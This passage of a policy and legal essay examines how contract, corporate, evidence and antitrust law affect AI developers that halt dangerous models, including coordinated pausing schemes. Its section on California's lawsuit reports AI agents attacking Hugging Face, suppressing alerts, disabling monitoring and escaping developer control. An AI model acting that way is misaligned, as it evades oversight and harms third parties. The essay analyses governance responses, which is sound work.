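A developer that halts voluntarily can't use section 264, so it must prove everything that section 261 requires. The official comment to section 261 helps somewhat by saying that performance can be impracticable if it would put other people at a risk out of proportion to its benefits. In 1918 Connecticut's highest court excused a fair association for calling off a baby show during a polio epidemic. But the association hadn't caused the epidemic, and nobody doubted that it was real. An AI developer, by contrast, built the model it is worried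 about, may think the danger is only 10% likely to be real, and could hardly claim that odd test results were unforeseeable when it signed the contract.

The difference gives developers a reason to wait for an order. Suppose damages owed to customers make up 40 of the 100 in delay costs, and an order excuses the developer from paying them but a voluntary halt doesn't. With a 30% chance of an order, the halting threshold rises from 8% to 8.9%. If the contract excuses both kinds of halt, the threshold falls to 6%. The effect will be smaller where a contract caps damages or already lets the developer suspend service for security reasons, as many software contracts do.

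A clause to excuse both kinds might read:

> The Developer may suspend work on a model if a test result or incident that it has recorded in writing leads it to believe in good faith that continuing would create a material risk of serious harm to others. It owes no damages for the resulting delay if it (a) tells the Customer within three business days; (b) gives the record to the Independent Evaluator within seven days; (c) suspends the same work for its own use and for all other customers; and (d) resumes once the Evaluator confirms that the risk is absent or contained. The Customer owes no fees for service it does not receive, and may end the contract if the suspension lasts more than 60 days.

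A developer that is late for ordinary reasons could abuse this clause by searching its logs for something odd, which it would probably find. Condition (c) is the best protection, because a company that is only looking for an excuse won't want to take the model away from its own researchers. It also stops a developer from suspending one unprofitable contract while serving customers who pay more. The evaluator is a weaker safeguard if the developer chooses and pays them.

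Customers will probably ask to exclude from this protection any dangers that the developer's own negligence caused. Any customer could then respond to a halt by demanding a trial over how the developer tests its models. It would be safer to exclude only dangers that the developer knew about when it signed the contract.

None of this helps with suppliers, because a developer's main duty under a contract for computing power is to pay, and a halt doesn't make payment impracticable. The developer could instead negotiate a right to postpone, say, a quarter of its reserved capacity for up to 30 days, and cover whatever the supplier can't recover by renting the chips to another customer. That customer may be a rival with weaker safeguards, which would work against the clause's purpose of reducing danger.

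### Directors and shareholders

Directors who vote to halt have strong legal protection. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, follows the business judgment rule. Its courts presume that directors acted properly if they had no personal stake in the decision, informed themselves and honestly believed they were serving the company. The courts then don't judge whether the decision was wise. A board that read the test log, heard from the engineers and voted for a two-week halt should win a lawsuit even if the danger turns out not to exist and the company loses half its customers to a rival.

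Directors who never ask about safety face a greater legal risk. In 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder of the ice-cream maker Blue Bell sue its directors, alleging that the board had no system for monitoring food safety before contaminated ice cream killed three people. Two years later a lower court allowed a similar claim against Boeing's directors over two 737 MAX crashes, and the parties settled for $237.5 million. Shareholders seldom win such cases because they must show bad faith. Courts are more receptive when a company has broken the law than when it has taken a business risk, but a large developer that breaks its own safety framework also violates SB 53, and shareholders could cite that violation in their suit.

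Anthropic and OpenAI's main company are public benefit corporations. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and a public benefit named in the company's charter. They can therefore halt to protect the public without claiming that shareholders will eventually profit. This legal form doesn't require them to halt, though. Members of the public can't sue over the balance, and in Delaware shareholders can sue only if together they own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, either 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Directors of an ordinary corporation would need to explain how a halt serves shareholders, but they can usually cite the lawsuits and lost customers that would follow a disaster.

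The larger legal risk comes from what the company told investors before it halted. American securities law doesn't require a company to disclose every important fact immediately, but it forbids misleading statements. Suppose the company said in November that its safeguards worked and the launch was on schedule, then halts in January, and its shares fall by 10%. Shareholders could claim that the November statements had inflated the price they paid. They would have to show that the company knew the statements were misleading or was reckless about whether they were, and an October test log showing that the safeguards had failed would be strong evidence. The halt may have alerted shareholders to the problem, but if the company had continued without disclosing it, more people would have bought at the inflated price.

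The rules are stricter when a company first sells shares to the public. Buyers can then recover losses caused by an important misstatement in the registration documents without proving that the company knew about it, and the federal safe harbour for forecasts doesn't apply. When Anthropic listed a delay among the risk factors in its prospectus, it was therefore taking an ordinary legal precaution as well as giving investors useful information. A developer can protect itself further by not promising release dates and by telling investors in advance which findings would make it stop.

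A board that halts alone faces mainly commercial risks: lost sales, departing staff and shareholders who may vote it out. The law firm Holland & Knight lists fiduciary duties and private lawsuits among the legal risks of AI pacing, but it was writing about agreements between rivals, which also raise antitrust problems.

### What a halt can prove in court

Federal Rule of Evidence 407 bars plaintiffs from using safety measures taken after an injury to prove negligence, other culpable conduct, a product defect or the need for a warning. For example, a tenant who falls on a broken step can't use the landlord's later repair to prove that the landlord had been careless. The rule exists partly because people might otherwise hesitate to make repairs. A developer's halt should usually count as such a measure if continuing would have made the same kind of harm more likely.

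Rule 407 bars plaintiffs from using a halt to prove negligence only if the halt came after their injury. Suppose a model corrupts one hospital's records on 1 February. The developer halts it on 10 February and restarts it on 1 March, and the model corrupts a second hospital's records on 15 March. The first hospital can't use the halt to prove negligence, but the second can because the halt came before its injury. The announcement of the halt is also good evidence of what the developer knew when it restarted the model. A developer that halts a model before it has hurt anyone isn't protected by Rule 407 if the model causes harm later.

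Rule 407 still lets the first hospital mention the halt for another purpose, such as rebutting a claim by the developer that stopping the model sooner was impossible. Many courts also hold that the rule doesn't cover investigations and test reports, since finding a fault doesn't make an accident less likely until somebody acts on it. If the announcement reads "we paused because tests in January showed that the model could evade its controls", a judge might exclude the pause but admit the statement about the January tests.

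The rule can give a developer less protection for an ordered halt than for a voluntary one. Several federal courts have declined to apply it to measures that an authority ordered the defendant to take, because defendants don't need encouragement to do what the law already requires. State courts have their own rules. California's is similar, but the state's Supreme Court held in 1974 that it doesn't apply to strict liability claims over defective products, where the injured person needn't prove carelessness.

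A legislature could close the timing gap by barring the use of a safety halt, or the developer's explanation of it, as proof of fault for any harm, whether the harm occurred before or after the halt. A developer that restarted without meeting its own restart condition would lose this protection. Injured people should still be able to use the test records behind the halt as evidence. Otherwise, companies would attach their worst results to the announcement to keep them out of court.

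### California's suit and the federal inquiry

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and breaking the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. No court has ruled on either claim.

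Bonta's office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had chosen to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, according to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Bonta isn't suing OpenAI for halting, but a developer deciding how much to reveal will notice that the complaint draws on the company's own disclosures. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports this use of the disclosures, and also that OpenAI had earlier admitted it didn't monitor its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. Bonta also cited the company's October report that internal agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and a research paper it published a month later on how more capable models are harder to supervise, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered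 Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

Staying silent wouldn't have protected OpenAI either. When the state questioned it, OpenAI said it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, more than it had disclosed publicly. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling the investigation. Hugging Face would have revealed the July attack whatever OpenAI did. A company can more easily hide a problem that never leaves its own servers, so the fear of supplying evidence probably discourages early halts more than late ones.

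The state asks for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation for each of the two named defendants, the total would be only $400,000. California courts have sometimes counted a violation for each person misled, which could make the total far higher. The state also wants the court to make OpenAI give up profits from the alleged misconduct and change how it works. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit seems to single out the company over a problem every major laboratory has identified. He also pointed to the technical reports the company has published since July. If OpenAI gets no credit for publishing them, rivals will have less reason to publish their own. A judge setting civil penalties under the Unfair Competition Law must already consider how long misconduct lasted and whether it was wilful, so a prompt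 halt could lower the penalties. A statute could make this explicit with a fixed reduction for any developer that stopped within a day of a finding and reported it.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating several AI companies. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reported that the agency hadn't said whether it had found any violation. About two weeks later, the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*, each subpoena runs to more than 50 pages and covers past incidents, safeguards and marketing, and the agency also plans to question senior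 executives under oath. The FTC had announced no charges by mid-October.

The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has suggested that developers who instruct agents in cybersecurity tests should be liable for any harm if the tests result in hacks. This would encourage developers to seal their test environments properly. It would also make running a dangerous test legally riskier than skipping it, unless a developer that skipped the test were at least as liable if its model later attacked somebody.

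### When danger justifies the decision

Two old cases about damaged property illustrate how far a justification defence might protect a developer that breaks a contract in order to halt. In 1910 Minnesota's Supreme Court held that a steamship's crew had acted reasonably in keeping it tied to a dock during a violent storm, but that the ship's owner still had to pay for the damage to the dock. In 1853 California's Supreme Court held that an official who had blown up a house to stop a fire from spreading through San Francisco owed the house's owner nothing.

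A rule like Minnesota's would help a halting developer little, because the developer could stop but would still have to pay its customers in full. The San Francisco rule fits better because the developer is also trying to protect the public. But neither case concerned a broken contract, so a legislature that wanted to give developers the San Francisco defence would have to write it into law. The law could require the developer to show that it recorded evidence of a serious danger to others, that no smaller measure would have been enough, and that it stopped for no longer than necessary.

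The statute should also require courts to judge the danger on the evidence available when the developer stopped. Suppose customers can claim 40 for the delay and the defence succeeds only if the danger turns out to be real. Most alarms at the halting threshold are false, so the developer should still expect to pay nearly all of it, and the threshold falls only from 8% to 7.8%. If courts instead judge the decision on what the developer knew and accept the defence three times in four, expected damages fall to 10 and the threshold falls to 6.5%. Legal fees and the wait for a verdict would reduce the benefit.

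A developer that carried on could use the same idea if it were sued over a disaster. It could argue that halting would have let a less careful rival take the lead, stopped its safety research, or cut off security teams that depended on the model. Anthropic already gives a version of the first argument as a reason for not promising to pause alone. If courts accepted it as a defence, developers would expect to lose less by carrying on, and the halting threshold would rise.

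Existing law wouldn't prevent this. California's AB 316 bars a developer from using the defence that an AI autonomously caused the harm, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee explains, but a developer could still argue that its own decision to continue was reasonable. A drafter can prevent the problem by limiting the new defence to losses caused by stopping and excluding injuries caused by the model. One exception may be justified, because cutting off a model that runs part of a hospital could itself hurt people. The law could give a developer time to transfer such users safely, provided it stopped everything else.

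### SB 813 and the case against a blanket shield

With California's SB 813, legislators nearly tied legal protection for developers to the wrong thing, a safety certificate. The bill's author, Jerry McNerney, weakened that proposal twice before Governor Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) analyses the March 2025 version, under which private bodies approved by the attorney general would have certified that a developer took heightened care. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) covers the May version, and GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final law.

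| Version | What earns protection | Effect in a lawsuit | If the developer ignores a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Certificate in force when the injury occurs | Complete defence to injury and property claims, except for intentional misconduct | Probably keeps the defence until it loses the certificate |
| May 2025 | Same | Court presumes reasonable care unless evidence shows otherwise | Injured person can use the warning to rebut the presumption |
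| Signed law | Audit that follows a recognised standard | Audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case | Court can weigh the warning against the audit |

No version of the bill makes protection depend on halting, and the March version could have discouraged halting. A certified company with the odd test log could have carried on and probably kept its defence, since ignoring a doubtful warning is careless but not necessarily intentional misconduct. If it had halted and reported the log, the certifier might have withdrawn the certificate. Certifiers could have avoided this by requiring developers to halt in such cases, but the bill left them to write their own standards and barred the attorney general from changing their plans.

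The signed law has little effect either way. Audits are voluntary, and Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* calls the exact meaning of the audit clause unclear, though it suggests that an audit may count in a developer's favour. An audit may also hurt the developer, because a companion law, AB 1405, requires the report to describe deficiencies and how to fix them, and requires the auditor to keep it for at least ten years. If the developer left a listed deficiency alone, the report would be strong evidence for anyone the model later injured.

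Supporters of a shield can argue that it rewards developers for accepting outside scrutiny. Senator Jerry McNerney's office stressed when it announced the first draft that developers would choose whether to seek certification and could lose it if they didn't meet the standards. A company may also see little point in spending more on precautions if it faces unpredictable lawsuits no matter how careful it is.

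The Judiciary Committee objected that immunity removes a reason to be careful and leaves injured people to bear losses that others caused. It also noted that Fathom, the bill's sponsor, hoped to become a certifier, and that applicants would have audited their own independence from the industry. If several certifiers compete for fees, developers can choose the most lenient one. In the decision model, a blanket shield made halting less likely than no law did.

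Even OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for federal law accepts liability for severe harms without a blanket safe harbour. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that the blueprint states this as a single principle and never defines "severe risk". The principle would therefore still allow a broad liability shield, such as one covering every certified model unless the developer intended harm.

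A safe harbour for halting can be much narrower. It would cancel damages for the delay and keep the halt itself out of evidence, on conditions like those in the sample contract clause. It would not protect the developer from liability for injuries the model caused before the halt or after a restart. Customers would bear part of the cost of false alarms, and a small business that had planned its year around the new model might suffer more than the developer. The statute could reduce customers' losses by requiring refunds and letting the parties agree on a fixed payment for each week of delay, as long as the payment cost the developer no more than an ordered halt would.

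## Letting competing developers halt together

Protection from lawsuits doesn't stop rivals from taking a developer's customers while it is halted. In the base case, halting costs the developer 100 in delay and 60 in exposure, while carrying on costs it 2,000 if the danger is real, so it halts when the probability of real danger is above 8%. Suppose that 80 of the 100 is business lost to rivals, a larger share than in the earlier example of an order binding the whole industry. If the rivals halt too, the delay costs only 20, which brings the total cost of halting to 80 and lowers the threshold to 80 / 2,000, or 4%.

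However, competitors that agree to stop work may be breaking antitrust law. If, for example, the agreement carries a one in twenty chance of losing 2,000 in damages and legal fees, its expected antitrust cost is 100. The joint halt then costs 180, the threshold rises to 9%, and the developer would do better to halt alone. An agreement helps only if its expected antitrust cost is less than the 80 in business that it saves.

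### When a promise is enough

Suppose two developers, whose models may share the same flaw, both put the chance of real danger at 6%. If both carry on, each expects to lose 120. If only one carries on, it still expects to lose 120 but gains the 80 in business that the other loses.

| Developer's expected cost at 6% | Rival halts | Rival carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Halts | 80 | 160 |
| Carries on | 40 | 120 |
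| Carries on, with a penalty of 60 for deserting a joint halt | 100 | 120 |

Without the penalty, the developers face a prisoner's dilemma. Each saves money by carrying on, whatever the other does, so both carry on and lose 120, when they would have lost only 80 by halting together. Exchanging promises to halt doesn't help, because each developer would gain by breaking its own.

The penalty turns the dilemma into a problem of assurance, in which a developer prefers to halt as long as it is confident that its rival will too. The same can happen without a penalty if a developer gains little by carrying on alone, perhaps because few customers can switch suppliers in two weeks. For a finding of 6%, any gain below 40 is small enough. In this example an agreement matters only for findings between 4% and 8%, because below that range neither developer wants a joint halt, and above it each would halt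 regardless.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that competition over safety is a collective action problem of this kind. They say companies are more likely to cooperate if they trust each other, gain more from shared caution, lose less by being cautious alone, gain less by cheating and suffer more if everyone cheats. Each of these except trust corresponds to a figure in the table's first two rows.

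Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) models a harsher situation, in which the first team to build a powerful AI wins everything. Each team chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1, the chance that its AI causes no disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest skill minus safety. If the teams know each other's skill, the leader chooses

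$$s = \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

up to a maximum of 1. Here $\Delta$ is its lead over the second team, and $e$ is the enmity between them, which is 1 if a team thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster. Were the leader any more careful, the second team would find it worthwhile to cut its own safety and overtake. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity, the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.4, the chance is 50%.

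In this model, disaster also becomes more likely as teams learn more about each other's capabilities. This complicates any scheme where developers warn each other about dangerous models, because a warning also reveals to rivals who is ahead. But the modeled teams can't sign contracts, so they can't use what they learn to stop together.

### Coordinated pausing

Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper from GovAI, designed a scheme that would let developers do so. It has five steps:

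1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, holds back that model and similar ones, and stops publishing related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The first developer contains the model, works out why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes once the models reach a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the one that began the pause.

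Halting together would make testing more attractive to developers. In the decision model, testing led to a loss of 39.6 for a developer, mostly from halts triggered by false alarms. If every halt is joint and carries a loss of 80, the loss from testing falls to 22.3. This advantage shrinks if rivals restart early, and Alaga and Schuett expect rivals to want to do so before the developer whose model failed, unless commitments are binding. The developer that found the danger would then lose more than those that hadn't tested.

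False alarms become a much bigger problem when one company's alarm stops everyone. Suppose four developers each test a model with the accuracy assumed earlier, so each test has a 21.6% chance of raising an alarm. The chance of at least one alarm is about 62%, although the chance that any of the four models is dangerous is only about 8%. If the tests raised false alarms for 1% of safe models rather than 20%, the chance of a pause would be about 11%. Alaga and Schuett want the danger threshold set very high because a pause is so intrusive, but they also warn against missing dangerous models. They don't specify how to balance the two risks.

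They also leave open how alike two models must be before one developer's failure stops another's work. A developer that has fallen behind would want a broad definition of similarity, because it would stop more of the rivals ahead of it. Members would also have to stop publishing frontier models for download, because nobody can recall a model that others have downloaded. This restriction makes sense for safety, but it could raise antitrust concerns because it would also benefit companies that charge for access to models on their own servers.

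### What antitrust law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But some, such as price fixing, are illegal per se, so courts condemn them without considering any justification. Agreements to restrict output usually fall into this category, and Holland & Knight warns that a court could see a joint slowdown as an agreement to restrict output. A safety argument is unlikely to save a "naked" restriction, whose only purpose is to limit production.

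Safety may not be a good argument under the rule of reason either. The National Society of Professional Engineers banned members from competing on price in its code of ethics, and argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The Act is based on the assumption that competition serves the public, and the Court left exceptions to Congress. Developers might therefore argue that a pause improves competition, for instance by giving customers a product they can trust, but they would have much more trouble arguing that competition in AI is too dangerous.

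Some antitrust lawyers are more optimistic. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and promote competition. He thinks they qualify for protection under the doctrine of ancillary restraints, which allows competitors to accept limits that a legitimate joint project needs. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, is more doubtful, but thinks a court might be more lenient towards a monitored pause triggered by a failed test, because the danger is catastrophic and would fall largely on outsiders.

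John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge told Clubic that the companies had limited their own options by talking about slowing down. He said they could have proposed developing safety protocols together, with slower releases as a consequence. Holland & Knight draws a similar contrast between agreeing to slow down and investing jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. But the difference is substantive, because a developer that sets its own timetable can keep working when the others stop, which a joint halt has to prevent.

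### The four versions

Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to run their scheme, and the antitrust risk varies greatly among them.

| Version | Who enforces the pause | Who permits a restart | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nobody, apart from public pressure | Each developer | Low |
| Pausing agreement | The developers, through contractual penalties | The developers together | High, possibly illegal per se |
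| Mutual auditor | Auditor | Auditor | Uncertain |
| Required pausing | Regulator | Regulator | Very low |

In the voluntary version, developers publish their test results and the public presses them to stop. Felstead sees little antitrust risk because each company decides for itself, and Section 1 applies only to agreements. But this version does nothing about the prisoner's dilemma, and a developer that runs its own tests can make sure its models pass.

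A pausing agreement is a contract with penalties and an independent arbitrator. Felstead thinks it carries a serious risk of being illegal per se, and Holland & Knight's warning about naked restrictions applies most directly to this kind of agreement. Alaga and Schuett, who stress that they aren't antitrust experts, suggest that developers could avoid the problem by each promising an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, to pause. The suggestion looks weak because the engineers' price rule was also a condition that an association imposed on its members.

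Under a mutual auditor arrangement, each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which tests their models. If any model fails, the auditor tells every developer to pause, and none may restart without its permission. Alaga and Schuett find this version especially promising. Felstead considers it easier to defend than a direct agreement, but points out that one company's failed test would still suppress another company's output.

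Lawyers call such an arrangement a hub and spokes. According to an article on AI agents published by Mondaq, separate contracts with a hub traditionally don't break the law unless the spokes have also agreed among themselves. Courts can infer that agreement, as the Supreme Court did in 1939 from a cinema chain's letter to eight film distributors. The letter listed all eight as recipients, so each knew what the others were being asked to do. Developers that sign a mutual audit contract would also know what the others were being asked to do. An embedded evaluator who monitors a single company avoids the problem, as long as a finding at that company doesn't stop work at another.

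In the mandatory version, the law requires developers to test their models and pause if one fails, and a regulator decides when they can restart. Felstead says this would largely remove the antitrust problem, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy.

### Why a pause that works is easy to prosecute

A plaintiff who challenges a joint halt must first prove that the developers agreed to it. Felstead observes that the features that make a pause hold (commitments, duties to notify, verification and consequences for leaving) also prove that an agreement exists and show its terms. In the two-developer example, the penalty of 60 solved the prisoner's dilemma, but it would also be written into a contract that a plaintiff could show the court.

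Customers can also sue for three times their losses, often in class actions, and state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials approve of the pause. Felstead thinks the prospect of years in court would discourage developers even if they were likely to win.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers what Holland & Knight calls partial protection. Courts judge qualifying joint research ventures by the rule of reason, and members that notify the government promptly can be liable only for actual damages rather than triple damages. If the 100 in expected antitrust cost consisted entirely of triple damages, this protection would reduce it to about 33, and the threshold for a joint halt would be 5.7%. But the Act's definition of a joint venture generally excludes agreements that restrict members' other research or the marketing of their own products. Two developers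 could therefore use the Act to run a safety laboratory together, but probably not to stop each other's training runs.

Developers take less legal risk by sharing warnings than by agreeing to halt. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that companies could usually exchange technical information about cyber threats without antitrust trouble. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* presents this as a useful model for reports of AI vulnerabilities and incidents, though it doesn't settle whether companies may coordinate release dates or the pace of development. A warning alone can be enough to make a developer halt. A developer that had put the danger at 2% might raise its estimate to 10% after learning that a similar model had escaped its test environment, and would then halt without any agreement. If the warning raised its estimate only to 6%, it would still need to know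 what its rivals were going to do before deciding whether to halt.

A joint standard can also break the law by being too low. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion because, after working together on cleaner exhaust technology, they agreed not to do better than the law required. Roger Alford, a law professor and former antitrust official, warns in Clubic's article that AI companies could face similar accusations if they agreed not to deploy safety measures. A restart condition should therefore set a minimum and leave every developer free to stay halted longer.

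### The offers of 2026

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June 2026, warned that AI systems might eventually design their own successors and that people could lose control of them. In a passage that Felstead quotes, the company said it expected that it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It wanted several well-resourced companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions and to be able to check on one another.

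"Pacing the Frontier", the petition in which AI company employees acknowledged the competitive pressure, asked the US government to support an international framework for slowing AI development. Axios reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need to slow down with White House officials.

Amodei (2026) went further in September, saying in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. He proposed embedded evaluators first, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, and eventually a global arrangement. Holland & Knight notes that the companies might limit computing power, the design of training runs and the use of AI to improve AI. Amodei acknowledged that some of this would need "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". Elsewhere, according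 to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, he asked only for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The two requests are very different, because competitors can talk about safety without limiting anyone's training runs.

Critics say developers give up nothing by making such offers. Fortune (2026) pointed out that Anthropic made its June offer a week after filing confidentially for a share listing, when it had just become the most valuable AI laboratory. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, remarked that Amodei was very concerned, but not concerned enough to delay the listing. He added that bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as a model for embedded evaluators, are effective only because the government can punish banks. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the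 request for an exemption "a ruse". Even OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google, and said the three companies had been working together on safety for several weeks.

Game theory gives the critics some support. In the two-developer example with the penalty, a developer that secretly intends to carry on still wants its rival to halt, because its expected loss then falls from 120 to 100. So it would make the same offer as a sincere developer. In 1990, the game theorist Robert Aumann made this point about promises in general.

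The best reply is that a sincere developer would also make its offer conditional. At 6%, halting alone brings a loss of 160 and carrying on a loss of 120, so a company that would gladly join a joint halt has good reason not to halt alone. Anthropic also committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else, which provides part of the verification its offer requires. If rivals met its conditions, Anthropic would have to halt or publicly refuse.

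Rivals are unlikely to test whether the offer is sincere while its conditions remain so general. An offer would be more credible if it named the companies that had to join, the work that would stop and the evidence that would count as verification. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter clearly requested a six-month pause in training and drew tens of thousands of signatures, but no laboratory paused. According to Felstead, this was because none could be confident the others would follow.

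A precise public offer to halt carries its own legal risk. In 2006 the FTC settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts. Its chief executive had told stock analysts on a call the terms on which the company would end a price war. The FTC called this an invitation to collude, although it didn't allege that the competitor had accepted. An offer to halt for safety is very different from an offer to raise prices, but a cautious lawyer would want officials to see it first.

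Talk of a joint halt can also make developers wait. In the decision model, a 30% chance of a joint halt costing 80 has the same effect on a developer as the cheap order, raising its threshold for halting alone to 9.7%. A scheme can reverse this effect by having the first developer stop at once and the others follow, as Alaga and Schuett's does. If the first developer thinks there is a 50% chance that its rivals will join it immediately, its expected cost is 120 and its threshold falls to 6%.

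### What has happened since October

Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported that by 7 October AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, but had found little sympathy. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had already said that a request for regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that established companies wanted to keep newcomers out. Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, who led antitrust enforcement under President Biden, thought existing law was sufficient. Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more welcoming and offered to meet any laboratory with a concrete concern. The department was reportedly considering new guidance.

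No guidance on joint halts seems to have appeared by early December. The Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November, but National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes the task force's job as coordinating law enforcement, developing guidance on prosecutions and advising on legislation. On 3 December the department told companies how it expected them to manage AI and obey existing laws. It also said it wouldn't be a "general regulator" of AI, according to *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026). Companies have little older guidance to rely on either. The antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026, as aicentral's *The "Safety" Cartel* noted.

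Congress has not acted either. Tam's *United States*, a survey from late November, reports that several bipartisan bills would require audits, testing before release or ways to shut down dangerous systems, but none has become law. Democrats won both houses in the November elections. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) identifies openings for bipartisan legislation, though divided government makes its scope and timing uncertain. Anthropic decided on its November halt by itself, not as part of a publicly announced pact.

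### The routes still open

A statute that required every frontier developer to halt after a specified finding would give the most protection and remove the prisoner's dilemma, because no developer could legally carry on and win customers while its rivals stopped. Felstead calls it the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, which would require risk plans, incident reports and independent review. Those duties would help reveal dangers but wouldn't require any developer to halt.

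Congress could instead exempt voluntary pacts from antitrust law if they meet certain conditions. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption. One said industries had long used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards, and another feared that technological change would soon make the rules obsolete. Many preferred guidance from the agencies, which is easier to correct.

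Guidance could state when officials would judge a pause under the rule of reason rather than treat it as illegal per se. Courts might find the guidance persuasive, but it wouldn't bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general. It could still be useful. If it cut the expected antitrust cost from 100 to 50, the threshold for a joint halt would be 6.5%, compared with 8% for halting alone.

Companies can get a more specific answer from a business review letter, in which the Justice Department says whether it currently intends to challenge a plan they have described. Developers would have the best chance with a plan that limits what they learn about each other. The auditor would announce that a certain kind of model had failed without naming its developer. Newcomers could join on equal terms, and nobody would discuss prices or launch dates. The pact would also expire after a year or so unless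 the department reviewed it again. Since reviews can take months, developers should request one before any model fails. The agencies can choose to work faster, as they did in March 2020 when they promised to answer requests about COVID-19 projects within seven days of receiving the necessary information.

The remaining route is a government-run scheme. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering a body to vet frontier models, based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under federal supervision. Such a body could notify developers of a failed test, order the pause and approve the restart, so developers wouldn't need to make promises to each other.

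How much protection this gave would depend on who made the decisions. In 1963 the Supreme Court let a dealer sue the New York Stock Exchange for having his private telephone lines to its members cut off, partly because no regulator could review what the exchange had done. In 1975 the Court protected the exchange's fixed commissions because Congress had given a federal agency the power to supervise them. A body that only hosted the developers' meetings would probably leave them exposed to antitrust suits, so officials should have the final say on each pause and restart.

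Section 708 of the Defense Production Act might allow a temporary version without a new statute. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and it gives participants a defence against antitrust claims if they follow the rules. The government used it in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment. Officials would have to find that a pause served national defence and that no less anticompetitive arrangement would work. The Act defines national defence broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure.

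None of these American measures would protect a developer from competition authorities elsewhere. Anthropic's June offer depends on companies in several countries stopping together, so European officials, at least, would need to approve the same terms.

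## Checking the design against other industries

A new law's effect on AI developers would be hard to measure because there are so few of them. Suppose they make eight worrying findings in the year before the law and eight in the year after, and the law raises the share that lead to a halt from a quarter to a half, so halts rise from two to four. Even if the law had done nothing, there would be about a one in nine chance of at least four halts in the second year.

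Oil companies, mines, factories, airlines and hospitals have used similar provisions for decades, so there are far more cases to study. But these industries differ from AI, where a few frontier developers compete fiercely, the harm they could do is rare but possibly enormous, and outsiders can hardly tell whether a model is dangerous.

### Stop-work authority on the Deepwater Horizon

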